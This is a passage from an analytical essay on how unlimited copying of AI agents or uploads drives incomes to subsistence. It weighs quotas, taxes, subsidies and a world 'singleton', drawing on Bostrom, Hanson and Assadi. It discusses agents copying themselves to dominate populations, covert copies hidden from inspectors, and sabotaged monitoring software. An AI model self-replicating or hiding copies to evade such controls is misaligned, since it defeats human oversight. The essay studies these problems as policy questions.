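Bostrom sees only two ways to prevent this. Society could stop agents without the valued traits from arising, or it could change the conditions so that selection favours those traits. He rejects the first as a general solution. Even exact copies can change as they learn or combine modules in new ways. Some of the original uploads would also want to copy themselves as much as possible, and their lineages would come to dominate the population even if no agent changed.

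That leaves taxes, subsidies and laws that change which agents multiply. Bostrom argues that these must apply everywhere, because otherwise selection acts between places that have them and places that don't. Suppose one country hosts the whole example trade and limits it to 1,500 agents, which holds the price at $2.50. If clients can hire agents abroad, foreign owners will add 1,000 more and bring the price down to $1.50, which returns the country's agents to subsistence. If demand then doubles, foreign owners will supply all the additional agents, and the country's share of the trade will fall from 60 per cent to 30.

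Bostrom therefore thinks only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. The term is broad. It covers a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a powerful AI, but also a stable alliance or a shared moral code that includes some means of enforcing itself.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives three separate solutions: world government, strong coordination between states, and defence that is much easier than attack. The third would let a community ignore its competitors. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win fights over land and displaced foragers from most good land. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them.

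A lineage that owned its own chips and power supply could likewise keep a disposition that made it less competitive, as long as nobody could seize them. Its share of all agents would still shrink, which Bostrom would count as a loss. In the forum discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, someone who appears to be Hanson similarly argues that strong defences might keep incomes high in countries that limit their populations, but would not ensure a high income for the typical person in the world.

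Assadi uses the three solutions to set a lower limit on the chance that competition, rather than choice, will shape the future. If someone gives each solution a 50 per cent chance of success, assuming the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent. This is a lower limit only if competition is certain to prevail when all three fail. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers.

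### What a copying quota would need

An authority can enforce a limit on copying only if it knows who is running agents. Copying a file leaves little trace, but a running agent needs hardware, so inspectors could measure computing power at data centres. That would also stop an owner from getting around the limit by splitting one large agent into many small ones. But if the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, mostly because agents need less computing power, a fixed limit on hardware would allow several times as many agents of that ability each year, and they would become easier to hide.

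The authority also has to make cheating unprofitable. At 1,500 agents and a price of 2.50 dollars, an unlicensed copy earns 1 dollar an hour more than it costs, or 1,000 dollars over a working life of 1,000 hours. If inspectors catch one such copy in ten, the fine has to exceed 10,000 dollars. A tighter quota makes evasion more profitable, so cutting the quota to 1,000 agents, which raises the price to 3 dollars, raises the necessary fine to 15,000 dollars. Hanson expected some covert copying even under a world government, perhaps hidden by cryptography.

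How the authority allocates the licences determines whether agents benefit. If it auctions them, owners will bid up to 1 dollar an hour for each one, so their agents will again earn only enough to cover their costs. The highest earners will also win the auction, so selection for income continues. If the authority allocates licences by lottery and forbids trading, the winners keep the extra dollar and high earners have no advantage in getting one. Selection for income and the reward for good work are then both much weaker.

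Assadi describes a quota of this kind that worked without any outside power. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved one spot along each day and policed the system themselves. A quota on agents would be harder to police this way, because nobody can see an agent on a hidden server as a fisher can see a stranger's boat in the next spot.

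States would have to check on each other as well. Countries could place large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke a copying treaty, as researchers have proposed for environmental treaties. Monitoring software is harder to trust. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to sabotage a program for verifying nuclear disarmament without making the fault obvious. The winning program could misidentify an object with very little fissile material as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

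Recent laws and bills address parts of the problem. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, mentions models that copy themselves among the risks of the most capable systems, but it does not limit the number of copies. In Ohio, House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would prohibit AI systems from owning property, including financial accounts and digital assets, and would assign their assets to the people or organisations responsible for them. Under such a law, an agent could not legally save up to copy itself. Its owner would decide whether to copy it, and could still make as many copies as the market would support.

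### Paying for a costly disposition

Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to bans, because a ban also stops the useful work that agents without the valued traits could do. Suppose a disposition costs an agent 30 cents an hour and earns it nothing. A foundation subsidises agents that have the disposition, but imitators sometimes collect the subsidy too. The table gives the hourly advantage of agents with the disposition over imitators, assuming that imitation costs nothing and that agents with the disposition always receive the subsidy.

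| Subsidy per hour | Imitators never collect it | Imitators collect it a quarter of the time | Imitators collect it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | −10 cents | −15 cents | −20 cents |
| 40 cents | +10 cents | 0 | −10 cents |
| 80 cents | +50 cents | +30 cents | +10 cents |

As with buyers who pay extra for friendliness, a larger payment can make up for imperfect checks unless imitators always collect it. Imitators also use up the foundation's budget.

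Even a subsidy that preserves the disposition does not lift agents above subsistence. With a 40-cent subsidy and no imitators, agents with the disposition can afford to work for 1.40 dollars an hour, so they displace the others and multiply until the price falls to that level. The foundation then pays 1,040 dollars an hour to support 2,600 agents, and the extra 10 cents goes to clients through the lower price.

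A tax of 40 cents on agents without the disposition would favour those with it just as strongly. The price would settle at 1.80 dollars, with 2,200 agents, and clients would bear the cost. The tax would raise no money once the taxed agents were gone, so it couldn't permanently fund a subsidy.

People who value a disposition could pay privately to preserve it, but Bostrom expects them to pay too little because its survival would be a public good. He also worries that more productive rivals might rob the agents people value, or influence governments to pass laws against those agents' interests.

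### Why a general income disappears

Paying every agent the same amount does not favour any disposition, and copying soon pushes wages down until agents are back at subsistence. Suppose a government gives each agent in the example trade 50 cents an hour. Agents can then afford to work for 1 dollar an hour, and copying continues until there are 3,000 of them. Each agent's wage and payment together come to 1.50 dollars an hour, which only just covers its costs. The government spends 1,500 dollars an hour, and clients get cheaper work.

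A larger payment is worse. If the government guarantees 2 dollars an hour, agents can fund copies without working, and their number doubles about every 29 days. A thousand agents become more than 6 million in a year, while the economy would become only 4.6 times as large if it grew as fast as agent capacity did in the year to mid-2026. Bostrom likewise concludes that a guaranteed-income programme would quickly go bankrupt if copying were unlimited. If the number of agents were capped at 1,500, the 50-cent payment would cost 750 dollars an hour and raise each agent's income from 2.50 dollars to 3 dollars.

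A minimum wage has a similar weakness. Hanson agreed in an interview with Gizmodo that such laws could force emulations' wages up. Suppose the minimum is 2.50 dollars an hour. Clients will hire 1,500 agents, but owners will create more as long as the average agent covers its costs. If agents have to keep running while they look for work, copying stops at 2,500 agents, when 1,000 are idle at any time and average income is back at 1.50 dollars an hour.

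The government could instead pay each lineage a fixed sum, so that extra copies bring in no extra money. Suppose ten lineages each receive 100 dollars an hour and have no other income. Nine of them keep four agents each, at 25 dollars an hour per agent. The tenth copies itself until it has 66 agents, each receiving about 1.50 dollars an hour. The average income is then nearly 10 dollars an hour, but most agents are at subsistence. In the discussion of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a reply that appears to be from Hanson says that his predictions mostly concern the median income, which is about 1.50 dollars here. The nine other lineages could still afford costly dispositions for as long as the payments lasted.

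### Hanson's case against stopping it

Hanson sees less need to keep agents above subsistence. He argues that an upload that copies itself at low wages has chosen many poorer copies over one richer one, much as parents give up some leisure and money to have children. In *The Age of Em*, he adds that poor emulations "need not suffer physical hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness", and that humans and other animals have usually lived near subsistence.

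The economist Bryan Caplan, who quotes these passages in a review for Econlib (2016), thinks Hanson greatly overstates how well emulations would live. He says parents whose child was destined for a subsistence wage would feel even worse on hearing that most animals had shared that fate. An agent that earns only its running costs might be comfortable, miserable or not conscious at all. But being comfortable would not make it honest or friendly to humans, so Hanson answers only part of Bostrom's concern.

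Hanson also argued in 1994 that copying increases total wealth, so governments could make almost everyone better off by taxing copies and compensating people whose wages fall. A tax of 1 dollar an hour on each agent in the example trade would stop copying at 1,500 agents and raise 1,500 dollars an hour, but the agents would remain at subsistence after tax. Hanson noted that, counted per copy, such a tax would transfer money from the poor to the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise because segregated groups are more likely to revolt.

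In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson also warns that a government without outside rivals is freer to suppress dissent and entrench itself, and that its failure would affect the whole world. He notes that large software systems, legal codes, firms and empires tend to become more rigid or decay with age, while industries with many competing firms keep innovating. He leaves open whether global governance would decay in the same way, or whether keeping it simple and modular would prevent this. A worldwide register of agents would be both a software system and a legal one, so both its code and its rules might become rigid or decay.

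Bostrom accepts that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny, and he does not conclude that people should start building one now. Assadi suggests that coordination between states may be more promising than world government. He also doubts that anyone could achieve much, because the theory that makes competition look dangerous also implies that deliberate decisions have little influence on history.

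Local controls could still last for some time if they slow growth only slightly. Suppose two regions start with equal numbers of agents, and the number in one grows 4.6-fold a year. If protecting honest or friendly agents slows growth in the other to 4.5-fold, that region will still have about 45 per cent of all agents after ten years. If protection slows growth to 2.6-fold, its share will be about 0.3 per cent.
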